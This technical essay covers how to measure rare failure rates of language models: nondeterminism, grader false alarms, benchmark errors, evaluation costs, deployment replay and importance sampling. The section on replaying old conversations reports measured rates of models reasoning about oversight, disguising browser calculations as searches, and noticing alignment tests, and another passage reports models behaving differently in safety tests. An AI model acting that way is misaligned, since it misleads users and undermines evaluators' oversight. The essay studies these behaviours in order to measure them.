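A tester might try to remove the variation within inputs by setting the model's temperature to zero. Temperature controls how heavily sampling is weighted toward the most likely next token. At temperature zero the model always picks the most likely token, which should make every $p_i$ either 0 or 1, so a single pass over the inputs would be exact.

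Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero, because it changes the quantity being measured. For example, if a true-or-false test has one-token answers and the model's chance of being right varies evenly across questions from one third to 1, the model's average score is 67%. At temperature zero, the model always passes the questions where that chance was above one half and always fails the rest, which raises its average to 75%.

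The distortion can be much worse for rare failures. If a one-token answer is wrong once in 100,000 tries on every question, the wrong token is never the most likely one, so the failure rate measured at temperature zero is zero, even though users at the normal temperature still see failures. Angell and colleagues found that many requests that produced harmful answers under repeated sampling produced none at temperature zero.

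Majority voting also reduces within-input variation, but it changes the failure rate being measured. On the template about harvesting fruit, Kim and colleagues estimated that Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite failed 0.87% of the time with a vote over 4 answers and 0.095% with a vote over 16. The lower figure applies to a product that takes a majority vote over 16 answers, but not to one that shows users a single answer. Averaging the pass-or-fail scores of separate answers reduces the noise without changing the failure rate.

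Temperature zero may not make the answers repeatable. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes giving Qwen3-235B, a large openly available model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City".

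The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch size affects the order of the additions. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that when two tokens are almost equally likely, a difference in the last digit can change which one ranks first. One different token can then change the rest of the answer.

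Different wording is harmless if the answer is still correct, but scores can change too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) ran models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size. For one small reasoning model, accuracy on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition had a standard deviation of up to 9% across these settings. Higher-precision arithmetic almost eliminated this variation. Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, reports that changing only the software routine for attention, one of a model's main calculations, changed the output text on 39 to 55% of prompts.

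Engineers can remove this variation, but the software then runs more slowly. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the relevant calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, the best version of the rewritten software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for its own version. That version also lets a tester fix the random seed, the number that determines the random choices, so that answers are repeatable even above temperature zero.

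A fixed seed makes a test reproducible without making its estimate more precise. If every input fails once in 100,000 tries, a full pass with one seed might produce zero failures however many times the tester repeats it, and a pass with another seed might always produce two. Users' requests run with many different seeds, so the tester still needs about 100 passes with different seeds for 10% precision. One pass is enough only if the product runs deterministically with the test's settings and software, and users can send only the inputs on the list.

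## When the grader errs more often than the model

The calculations so far assume that the grader is always right. But suppose it wrongly fails one good answer in 1,000, and the model's true failure rate is one in 100,000. The test will then produce about 100 false alarms for every real failure. Running more trials doesn't improve this ratio, because false alarms and real failures increase at the same rate.

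### The observed failure rate

A grader can make two kinds of mistake. It can flag a good answer as a failure, and the false alarm rate, f, is the share of good answers it flags. It can also miss a real failure, and the sensitivity, s, is the share of real failures it catches. The observed rate, a, is the share of all trials that the grader flags:

$$a = p\,s + (1-p)\,f.$$

For $p = 10^{-5}$, $f = 10^{-3}$ and a grader that catches every real failure,

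$$a = 0.00001 + 0.99999 \times 0.001 \approx 0.00101.$$

Ten million trials would produce about 100 real failures and 10,000 false alarms, so the observed rate would be about 101 times the true one, and about 99% of the flagged answers would not be failures. The result would still look precise, because a count of 10,100 has a standard error of only 1%. A billion trials would narrow the confidence interval tenfold around the same wrong value.

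Missed failures distort the estimate less than false alarms do. A grader that catches only half the failures halves their contribution to the estimate, while false alarms can inflate the total a hundredfold or more. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe this problem at Pinterest, where a language model labels samples of content to estimate how often users see material that breaks the rules. If the true share is 0.1%, a grader with 90% sensitivity and a false alarm rate of 0.1% makes the estimate 90% too high. They therefore write the grader's instructions mainly to reduce false alarms. They also found that when label quality limits the estimate's accuracy, labelling more content doesn't make the estimate more trustworthy.

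Missed failures and false alarms cancel out when the true failure rate is $p = f/(1-s+f)$. For a grader with 90% sensitivity and a false alarm rate of $10^{-3}$, this is about 1%. Such a grader can be nearly right on an ordinary benchmark but overestimate the failure rate of a very reliable model by a factor of 100.

### Solving for the true rate

If the tester knows s and f, rearranging the formula gives the true failure rate:

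$$p = \frac{a-f}{s-f}.$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) traces this correction to Rogan and Gladen, who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests. The tester has to estimate s and f from a calibration set, a collection of answers that both people and the grader have marked.

The correction becomes unstable when the uncertainty in f is larger than p. In the example, the observed rate is 0.00101. If the tester estimates f as 0.0009 instead of 0.001, the corrected failure rate is 0.00011, which is 11 times too high. If the estimate of f is 0.0011, the corrected rate is −0.00009, which is impossible. (*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* warns about a separate instability that arises when $s-f$ is small. Here $s-f$ is close to 1, and the trouble comes from subtracting two nearly equal numbers in the numerator.)

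Errors of this size are normal even with a large calibration set. With 100,000 good answers marked by people, the standard error of f is 0.0001, and the corrected rate is negative nearly half the time, however many trials the tester runs. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which applies the correction to reviews of scientific papers, sets negative estimates to zero. For a rare failure, that would often make the model appear never to fail when the measurement is actually unreliable.

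The variance of the corrected estimate shows where the uncertainty comes from:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) \approx \frac{1}{(s-f)^2}\left[\frac{a(1-a)}{n} + p^2\operatorname{Var}(\hat s) + (1-p)^2\operatorname{Var}(\hat f)\right].$$

Only the first term shrinks as the number of trials, n, grows. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that with unlimited trials the width of the confidence interval depends only on the calibration set. In one of their examples, about 200 calibration answers give an interval 10 percentage points wide. An interval that wide is useful for a model that is right 70% of the time, but 10 points is 10,000 times a failure rate of $10^{-5}$.

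The table assumes $p = 10^{-5}$ and a grader that catches every failure. The last two columns show what is needed to limit each source of error, taken alone, to 10% of $p$.

| False alarm rate | Share of flags that are real failures | Trials needed if f is known exactly | Good answers people must mark to estimate f |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | 0.1% | 10 billion | 10 billion |
| $10^{-3}$ | 1% | 1 billion | 1 billion |
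| $10^{-4}$ | 9% | 110 million | 100 million |
| $10^{-5}$ | 50% | 20 million | 10 million |
| $10^{-6}$ | 91% | 11 million | 1 million |

If people marked ten million answers, they could count the failures themselves and would not need the grader. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which a corrected grader gives a more precise estimate than the human marks alone. A grader that catches every failure meets this condition if its false alarm rate is below about p. None of the seven grader models they tested met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, although one did on an easier benchmark.

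False alarms also undermine the shorter test that only puts an upper limit on the failure rate. That test needs 300,000 trials without a failure, but at a false alarm rate f of $10^{-3}$, the grader would flag about 300 of them even if the model never failed. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts for this by converting a limit L on the true rate into a limit of $f + (s-f)L$ on the observed rate. With L at $10^{-5}$, the tester has to distinguish an observed rate of 0.00100 from one of 0.00101. Even if f is known exactly, a model that never fails would need about 62 million trials to have an 80% chance of passing at 95% confidence.

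### Humanity's First Exam

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a benchmark from Google, gives a realistic idea of how often a good grader errs. Kelly and colleagues collected 544 prompts that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. They ran each prompt six times on each of 18 models, producing 58,752 answers.

The prompts were chosen because models failed them. At least one of five models had to fail each original prompt at least once in four attempts, and the variants were tested in a similar way on seven models. At least three of four people also had to solve the original without tools. The final set has 136 families, each with one original and three variants that change details such as names or layout. Because of this selection, the failure rates are probably higher than they would be on everyday questions. Most of the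 18 models came out after the collection ended, so the selection did not target them directly.

The table shows results for six of the models. The last column is the estimated chance that a model answers all four prompts in a family correctly four times each, which requires 16 correct answers.

| Model | Single answers correct | All 16 answers in a family correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
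| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Nearly every model could solve at least one prompt in nearly every family, so the failures were mostly due to inconsistency. On average, about half of the shortfall in the last column came from prompts that a model failed all six times, and half from prompts it failed only sometimes. The models often failed the same prompt. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant but made few mistakes on the other three prompts.

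About 73% of the wrong answers involved misreading an image, most often a position, a direction or a number of objects, although people found the vision prompts the easiest. Longer reasoning helped much less with vision tasks than with text. When Kelly and colleagues lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's effort setting from high to low, its 16-answer score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks.

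Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers by comparing each with a reference answer or a list of requirements. Kelly and colleagues then had Claude Fable 5.2 examine one wrong answer from each combination of model and prompt that had any. Claude flagged as possibly correct or defensible about 3% of the answers marked wrong, which is about 0.3% of all answers.

They call this 0.3% rate low, and it is low enough for their purpose. About 10% of all answers failed, and the best model beat Claude Opus 5.5 by 6.6 percentage points on single answers, so an error of 0.3 points changes little. But 0.3% is 300 times a failure rate of $10^{-5}$. With the same false alarm rate, a test of ten million trials would produce about 30,000 false alarms and 100 real failures. The true false alarm rate could be lower, since some "possibly correct" answers may be wrong and simpler questions leave less room for dispute.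 The audit also covered only answers marked wrong, so it doesn't measure how often the grader marked failures as correct.

### Wrong reference answers

Even a grader that compares answers perfectly will raise a false alarm every time the model correctly answers a question whose reference answer is wrong. One wrong reference in a pool of 100,000 questions adds $10^{-5}$ to the observed failure rate of a model that always gets that question right. In the results, the question looks the same as one the model always fails. Repeating the question or taking a majority vote doesn't reveal the difference, so someone has to read it.

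Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, checked samples from 15 benchmarks on which models had stopped improving. They gave each question to several models and inspected every question that at least one model answered differently from the reference. Among 300 questions from GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, they found 26 that were badly written and one with a wrong reference answer. One of the badly written questions mentioned ten cattle stalls and later called them "the twenty stalls".

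Removing or correcting these 27 questions cut the average number of errors per model from 10.1 to 5.2, so about 48% of the apparent errors came from the benchmark. On SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems, the share was 77%. The true counts of faulty questions may be higher, because the check misses any question where all the models agree with a wrong reference answer.

OpenAI's o1, one of the strongest models at the time, still had two real failures on the 274 remaining GSM8K questions. Kim and colleagues later cited this work for a remaining failure rate of around 0.1%, but two out of 274 is 0.7%, with an exact 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 2.6%.

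Checking questions more carefully takes a lot of work and often means discarding them. Kelly and colleagues had 251 families that people had found easy, and a further audit removed 115 of them for reasons including ambiguous wording, wrong reference answers, grading problems and variants that had changed the task. Experts make mistakes too. Vendrow and colleagues compared their corrections with those of 14 experts who had checked another benchmark, and they disagreed on one of the 100 shared questions, where an expert had replaced a correct reference with a wrong one.

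### Re-checking flagged answers

A less laborious remedy is to have people re-check only the answers that the grader flags. In the example with a false alarm rate of $10^{-3}$, ten million trials produce about 10,100 flags. At one minute each, reading them takes about 168 hours, compared with about 167,000 hours for all ten million answers. If the reviewers make no mistakes, they remove every false alarm, and the tester no longer needs to know f.

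But the reviewers have to be very accurate. If they wrongly confirm 1% of the 10,000 false alarms, they add 100 false failures to the 100 real ones and double the estimate. A second reviewer could read the 200 or so confirmed failures in a few hours and would remove most of these mistakes, unless both reviewers tend to misjudge the same answers.

*When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (Rohlfs, Vergara Bosse and colleagues, 2026) describes many false alarms at MagicSchool, a company that makes AI tools for schools. The company's graders had flagged 140,000 failures in 2.5 million evaluations over six months, and a second model could not corroborate 94% of them. In one incident, an upgrade to a grader's underlying model cut the pass rate for factual accuracy from 97% to 11% in a day, although the product had not become less accurate.

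They tested 21 graders, each looking for a different fault, on 2,482 artificial cases. Only 24 of the 4,002 flags were real failures. They then rewrote the instructions to flag only clear and serious faults, chose the best model for each grader, and ran many of the graders up to five times per case, flagging a case only if it failed every run. This reduced the flags to 88, of which 43 were real. The other 45 were false alarms from about 52,000 judgements, a rate of roughly 9 in 10,000, which is still close to the $10^{-3}$ in the example.

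Requiring every run to agree also makes the grader miss more failures. If a grader catches 95% of failures in each run and its misses are independent, requiring five runs to agree catches only 77%. Repeated runs of the same grader also tend to share mistakes, so they remove fewer false alarms than independent graders would.

Re-checking flagged answers doesn't find the failures the grader missed. Even after a perfect re-check, the estimate converges to $sp$ instead of $p$, where $s$ is the grader's sensitivity. If $s$ is 90%, ten million trials contain about ten missed failures, and a reviewer reading passed answers at random would have to read about a million to find one. Testers can instead plant known failures and count how many the grader catches. Rohlfs and colleagues did this with 12 to 79 cases per grader, and the final versions of the graders caught every one. The lower end of the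 exact 95% interval for sensitivity is still only 73.5% with 12 cases, and 95.4% with 79. They also made the planted failures obvious on purpose, so the graders may miss more of the subtle failures.

In the worst case, the grader flags nothing and there is nothing to re-check. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) studied an AI agent that takes food and drink orders in *Catching One in Five*. Its automatic quality check passed all 100 conversations in one batch, but human reviewers found 23 distinct defects in them. The check failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, gave no reply or broke a fixed rule, and it ignored the scores from the model that graded quality. In a set of 220 conversations, that model had noted a suspected bug in 125, and the check passed them all. If s and f are both zero, the correction formula becomes zero divided by zero, so it can't recover the true rate from such a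 check. This was a small study of one company's product, but it shows why testers should confirm that a check can fail a conversation before trusting a run with no failures.

### Exact checkers

The tester can avoid most of these problems when a program can compute the right answer. Kim and colleagues' templates allow this because the numbers in the blanks determine the answer. Vendrow and colleagues found few or no faulty questions in the logic benchmarks they checked, which programs had generated.

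An exact checker can still make mistakes, for instance when it extracts the final number from an answer written in prose. If it misreads one correct answer in 10,000, perhaps because of a comma in "1,200", it will produce ten false alarms for every real failure when the model's failure rate is $p = 10^{-5}$. But a tester who finds the fault can fix the checker and regrade all the stored answers with very little computation.

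For computer code, the tester can run the model's program and see whether it works. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measures rare failures this way, with tests that run each function the model writes. Correct tests produce few false alarms, but they miss any fault they don't trigger. Writing them also takes skilled work for each task, and no such test can determine whether a reply gives usable help with a weapon. Measuring rare failures of that kind still requires a model or a person to grade the replies, and people to re-check those flagged as failures.

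## When ten million trials are affordable

In their abstract, Kim and colleagues call standard sampling "infeasible under limited compute budgets", so whether the claim holds depends on the budget. Ten million trials can cost $1,200 or $4 million. A university group can afford $1,200, but $4 million is a small sum only for a company that builds and runs large models.

### What different evaluators can pay

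Hugging Face reports that academics, government safety institutes and journalists who independently test the strongest models now hit budget limits before technical ones. Running one agent through GAIA, a benchmark of tasks for AI assistants, has cost as much as $2,829. Comparing six models on PaperBench, with three runs each, would cost more than $150,000.

Better-funded outside evaluators also run far fewer than ten million trials. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, tested six models on 398 tasks for the UK's AI Security Institute, with ten attempts per task, for a total of 23,880 attempts. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 attempts would have about a 21% chance of appearing in that sample. Cottier (2025), in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, estimated that thorough and timely testing of new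 AI abilities would cost perhaps millions of dollars a year.

In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's bill for computing and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. At that rate, the company spends $4 million in less than an hour, and the $400 million needed for 1% precision in less than four days. The $4 million and $400 million figures are also based on customers' prices, and a developer probably pays less to run its own model on its own hardware.

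The table shows what three example budgets buy at a failure rate of one in 100,000, with 10,000-token answers from GPT-6.2 Astra costing $0.40 each.

| Evaluator | Budget | Trials | Expected failures | Relative standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University group, spending as much as Kapoor and colleagues did on all their agent runs | $40,000 | 100,000 | 1 | 100% |
| Outside evaluator, spending a year's budget on Cottier's scale | $2 million | 5 million | 50 | 14% |
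| Developer, spending 1% of Anthropic's quarterly bill | $100 million | 250 million | 2,500 | 2% |

The university group can't estimate the rate. The outside evaluator can get a usable estimate, but only by spending its whole annual budget on one model. The developer could measure 25 models or versions with 10% precision.

### Small models with short answers

If the model is as cheap as GPT-5 nano and its answers are short, the university group's $40,000 pays for more than 300 million trials. Kim and colleagues' experiment shows that a university group can generate more than ten million answers. They stored 16 answers to each question from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, 40 from gpt-oss-20b-low and 32 from Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. If they did this for all nine templates, they generated about 79 million answers. At 300 tokens per answer and $0.40 per million tokens, that output would cost about $9,500.

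Ten million new answers from gpt-oss-20b-low would be no more than the researchers stored for two and a half templates. For small models, "infeasible" therefore describes the researchers' full design, with its 100 repetitions, better than a single measurement.

Plain sampling is therefore enough for anyone who uses the small model itself. For example, a company that sorts its customers' emails with gpt-oss-20b can run the model on ten million random draws from those emails, provided it can grade the results. Small models are also useful for checking a cheaper sampling method against plain sampling before the method is used on a large model.

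But a small model's failure rate is weak evidence about a larger model's. Even the three small models that Kim and colleagues tested fail on different questions. The table gives their failure rates with a majority vote over 16 answers. "None found" means that the model answered all of about 100,000 questions correctly with a majority vote over eight answers.

| Template | Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | gpt-oss-20b-low | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite |
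|---|---|---|---|
| Dice | 7.2% | 2.6% | 0.34% |
| Sugar and water | 0.020% | None found | None found |
| Harvesting fruit | 0.31% | None found | 0.095% |
| Juggling | 0.11% | 0.052% | None found |

On the dice template, gpt-oss-20b-low fails nearly eight times as often as Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. On the fruit template, gpt-oss-20b-low has no recorded failures, while Gemini fails about once in 1,000 questions.

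The causes of failure differ too. About 86% of Qwen's failures on the sugar template come when the recipe's ratio has a 1 for cups of water, because the model then tends to convert cups into teaspoons unnecessarily. About 81% of Gemini's failures on the fruit template involve a field of 35 hectares or square yards, and one recurring mistake is in multiplying 35 by 43. A larger model may have neither of these faults but several others. A tester might reasonably expect it to fail less often, but would have to run it to measure how much less.

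### Falling prices

Larger models might become affordable if prices keep falling. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, found that the lowest price of reaching a fixed score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, across five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, for about $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question.

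At 13-fold a year, a hundredfold saving takes

$$\frac{\ln 100}{\ln 13} \approx 1.8 \text{ years},$$

which would bring a $4 million test down to $40,000. The pace depends on how new the level of performance is. Roodman and Bye found that the price falls at a rate of 75-fold a year when a model first reaches a score, but only 4.7-fold two years later. A hundredfold saving would take about 13 months at the first pace and three years at the second. *The Price of Progress* (2025) gives a lower estimate of 5-fold to 10-fold a year, which means two to three years.

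All of these figures track the cheapest model that reaches a given score, which keeps changing. A tester who wants the failure rate of one particular model has to pay that model's price, which falls much more slowly. GPT-6.2 Astra costs 20% less per token than GPT-6 Astra, and GPT-6.2 Sol costs the same as GPT-6.1 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis. Hugging Face gives an output price of $75 per million tokens for the older Claude Opus 4.1, compared with $40 for GPT-6.2 Astra today. Among cheap models, it lists Gemini 2.0 Flash at $0.40, the same price as GPT-5 nano. Customers now get a much better model for their money, but the cost of ten million answers from a leading model has fallen by about half rather than a hundredfold.

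The falling price of a fixed score does help a company that needs only a certain level of ability and can wait for a cheaper model to reach it. The company would still have to measure the cheaper model's failure rate, since two models that both score 75% on a science test can differ greatly in their rare failures. If it wants fewer failures each year, the saving soon disappears, because a 13-fold fall in price pays for only about one more nine of reliability.

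#### Longer attempts

Testers are also giving models far more tokens per attempt. McFadyen and colleagues raised the published limits from about 16,000 tokens per attempt to ten million for HealthBench (medical conversations), from 64,000 to five million for Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions), and from one million to ten million for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath. Their limits cover input, reasoning and output together. Performance on several benchmarks kept improving well beyond the usual limits, and newer models usually did better than older ones when the limit was high.

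If a model used its whole allowance, the increase on Humanity's Last Exam would be 78-fold, which would cancel about 1.7 years of price falls at 13-fold a year. Even if OpenAI billed every token at GPT-6.2 Astra's lowest rate, $0.40 per million for cached input, an attempt of five million tokens would cost $2 and ten million attempts would cost $20 million. At 30 million tokens per attempt, the limit McFadyen and colleagues set for SWE-Bench Pro's software tasks, ten million attempts would cost at least $120 million.

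Those limits are appropriate for testing the most a model can achieve. A company measuring how often its product fails needs to use only the product's own limit, which may be much lower.

Some tests are also needed before prices fall. Cottier pointed out that an ability becomes cheap for many people soon after the first model acquires it, so evaluators who want to prepare for its effects have to test it while testing is still expensive. A developer deciding this month whether to release a model has to pay current prices, even if the test will be cheaper in 2028.

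### Answers generated for real users

Once a model is in use, the service generates answers anyway, so the tester only has to pay for grading. At three billion messages a day, ChatGPT produces ten million answers in about five minutes. If GPT-6.2 Sol graded them, reading 10,000 tokens and writing 300 for each answer, the grading would cost about $230,000, compared with $4 million to generate the same number of answers with GPT-6.2 Astra.

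Grading on this scale already happens. According to AiNews, OpenAI has used GPT-5.4 Thinking to review tens of millions of interactions with agents for actions that depart from the user's intent or break company policy.

Real traffic also avoids a weakness of artificial tests, which is that models can behave differently in them. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' decisions in safety tests and in similar real situations. All six had lower success rates in the tests. Telling an agent only that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for raised or lowered its success rate substantially, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

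#### Replaying old conversations

The most detailed published figures come from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026). The paper analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four versions of GPT-5, held between August 2025 and March 2026. To predict how a new model would behave, the researchers took conversations with an older model, cut each off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. A grader then checked these replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers applied the same grader to the new model's real traffic.

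A replay gives results before release, but the developer has to pay for every new answer. The answers are free only when the developer monitors a model's own traffic.

The table lists some of the rates they reported and the number of conversations needed to measure each with 10% precision. "Calculator hacking" means using the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search.

| Behaviour | Model and traffic | Rate per 100,000 | Conversations for 10% precision |
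|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning about oversight | GPT-5.2, real | 120 | 83,000 |
| Calculator hacking | GPT-5.4, real | 35.2 | 284,000 |
| Reasoning explicitly that it is in an alignment test | GPT-5.2, real | 18 | 556,000 |
| Calculator hacking | GPT-5.4, predicted from replays | 1.7 | 5.9 million |

All three rates from real traffic are well above one in 100,000. Dividing 1.3 million conversations evenly among the four versions would give each about 325,000, enough for a failure with a rate of $10^{-5}$ to appear about three times. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) acknowledges that the experiments couldn't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than one in 200,000 messages. This limit comes from the sample size, which a company with OpenAI's traffic could increase.

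A larger sample would not have corrected the prediction for calculator hacking, which was 21 times too low. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the replay software and the real product. When they removed the effect of those differences, the largest error for any behaviour was about 2.5-fold. Typical predictions were much closer, with a median error of 1.5-fold. Assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall, but the replays beat that assumption for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

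Agents are harder to replay because their tools can change files or send messages. Williams and colleagues tested replay on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, using another language model to simulate the tools' responses. When that model had access to the original session, the code as it stood at the time and other records, a GPT-5.4 grader could barely distinguish real sessions from simulated ones. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) now lists deployment simulation among the company's methods.

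#### The cost to users

Measuring a failure rate to 10% precision takes about 100 failures, and on live traffic each one reaches a user unless another safeguard stops it. A developer can release a model gradually, but at a failure rate of one in 100,000, even 1% of ChatGPT's traffic would produce those 100 failures in eight hours.

Using a model inside the company gives some warning of failures. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that failed in ways the existing tests had not captured. OpenAI paused internal access and added tests and monitoring before restoring limited access. But employees send far fewer requests than the public, and probably different ones.

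#### What the traffic leaves out

Rates measured on real traffic depend on what users asked. Williams and colleagues left out business accounts, requests from other companies' software, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. Their rates best represent the remaining traffic, and people who want help with something harmful may be more common in the traffic they excluded.

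The mix of requests also changes with new tools, world events and the time of year. For many behaviours, the rate varied more while one model was in use than between that model and the next, although changes to the model's instructions may explain some of this. Ten million answers from a single afternoon could therefore give a precise rate for that afternoon that is a poor estimate for the year. Spreading the sample over several weeks costs nothing extra.

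Privacy limits who can do this work. Williams and colleagues had software remove identifying details before the analysis, and they published only totals and comparisons. But if the grader raises one false alarm per 1,000 answers, people would have to read about 10,000 user conversations to re-check its flags on ten million answers.

Outsiders normally can't see the conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore tested WildChat, a collection of chats from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to make public. They replayed 100,000 of the chats with each of three models. The predicted rates were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when the predictions came from recent private traffic. Comparing predicted rates correctly identified the better of two models for a given behaviour 63.9% of the time. An outside evaluator can use public chats to learn roughly which failures are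 common, but has to pay for the models' answers, and 100,000 replays are too few to show that a rate is below one in 100,000.

Even a developer who replays a sample of one million ordinary conversations has less than a 10% chance of seeing a failure that occurs once in ten million. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations in which misbehaviour is likely, then correcting the estimate for the oversampling.

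## Sampling the inputs where failures cluster

In importance sampling, a tester runs more trials on the inputs where they expect failures. This makes the raw share of failures too high, so each failure on those inputs counts as less than one. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, traces the method's use for small probabilities back to nuclear shielding calculations in 1950. Importance sampling can greatly reduce the number of trials needed, but the reduction depends mainly on how many failures occur on other inputs.

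### The weighted estimate

As before, P(z) is the original probability of drawing input z, and q(z) is the probability that a trial on it fails. The tester now draws inputs from a different distribution, the proposal Q(z). A pass still scores 0, but a failure on input z scores the weight

$$w(z) = \frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}.$$

If the proposal makes an input 20 times likelier, a failure on it counts as one twentieth. The estimate is the average score over n trials,

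$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w(z_i)\,x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The mean score of one trial is

$$\sum_z Q(z)\,q(z)\,\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)} = \sum_z P(z)\,q(z) = p.$$

Q cancels out, so the estimate is unbiased under any proposal that leaves some chance of drawing every input that can fail. The choice of proposal affects only the variance:

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p) = \frac{1}{n}\left[\sum_z \frac{P(z)^2\,q(z)}{Q(z)} - p^2\right].$$

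With Q = P this is the familiar $p(1-p)/n$. The sum gets large when an input can fail but the proposal rarely draws it.

The variance is smallest when the proposal Q(z) is proportional to $P(z)\sqrt{q(z)}$, where P is the original distribution and q(z) is the chance that input z fails. If every input either always fails or always passes, this means drawing only the failing ones. Each trial then gives exactly p, so one trial is enough. Owen (2018), in *Monte Carlo*, calls such a proposal perfect but unattainable, since building it would require already knowing p. If every input has the same small chance of failing, the best proposal is P itself, and importance sampling saves nothing.

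### When 5% of the inputs hold 82% of the failures

Suppose a model's failure rate is one in 100,000, and the tester knows of a cluster, 5% of the inputs, that accounts for 82% of the failures. The failure rate is 16.4 per 100,000 inside the cluster and about 0.19 per 100,000 outside it. The tester can't distinguish the inputs any further, so the only choice is the share of trials, θ, to spend on the cluster. Compared with uniform sampling, the variance is multiplied by

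$$V(\theta) = \frac{0.82 \times 0.05}{\theta} + \frac{0.18 \times 0.95}{1-\theta}.$$

V is smallest at θ = 33%, where it equals 0.38. The efficiency gain is 1/0.38, or 2.6, so 3.8 million trials are enough instead of ten million. Neyman allocation also gives 33% when it accounts for each group's size as well as its standard deviation, as in *TS-Neyman* (2026).

A gain of 2.6 is small for such a strong pattern. The 3.8 million trials would produce about 205 failures inside the cluster and only about five outside it. The estimate for the 18% of the failure rate outside the cluster depends on those five failures, and it contributes about two thirds of the variance.

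For a cluster with a share a of the inputs and a share s of the failures, the best possible gain is

$$\frac{1}{\left(\sqrt{s\,a}+\sqrt{(1-s)(1-a)}\right)^2}.$$

However small the cluster is, this can't exceed 1/(1 − s).

| Share of failures in the cluster | Gain if the cluster is 5% of inputs | Gain if it is 1% of inputs | Limit for a tiny cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 82% | 2.6 | 3.8 | 5.6 |
| 95% | 5.3 | 9.8 | 20 |
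| 99% | 9.8 | 25 | 100 |
| 100% | 20 | 100 | None |

A hundredfold saving from a single cluster therefore requires at least 99% of the failures to be in it.

On ordinary benchmarks the gains can be smaller still. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) divided benchmark questions into five groups and allocated trials among them almost optimally. The mean squared error was about 84% of that from uniform sampling, a gain of 1.2.

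### Failures that the proposal rarely reaches

Suppose the tester in the example trusts the cluster too much and spends 99% of 100,000 trials on it. Only about one run in 530 will include a failure among the other 1,000 trials. Nearly every run will therefore miss the 18% of the failure rate that lies outside the cluster, and its confidence interval will not reflect the omission. When a run does include such a failure, that failure has a weight of 95 and adds 95 times the true failure rate to the estimate. The estimate is unbiased only because these rare, huge overestimates balance the many runs that miss the 18%. Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage.

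Owen gives the example of a software project with ten tasks of random length, which normally takes about 18 days and has a probability of about 3 in 100,000 of taking more than 70. His first proposal distribution made every task four times as long on average. One of the 10,000 simulated projects then carried 43% of the total weight, and the whole sample was worth about five equally weighted projects. When he lengthened only the four tasks on the project's critical path, the variance was about 1/1,200 of that of plain sampling.

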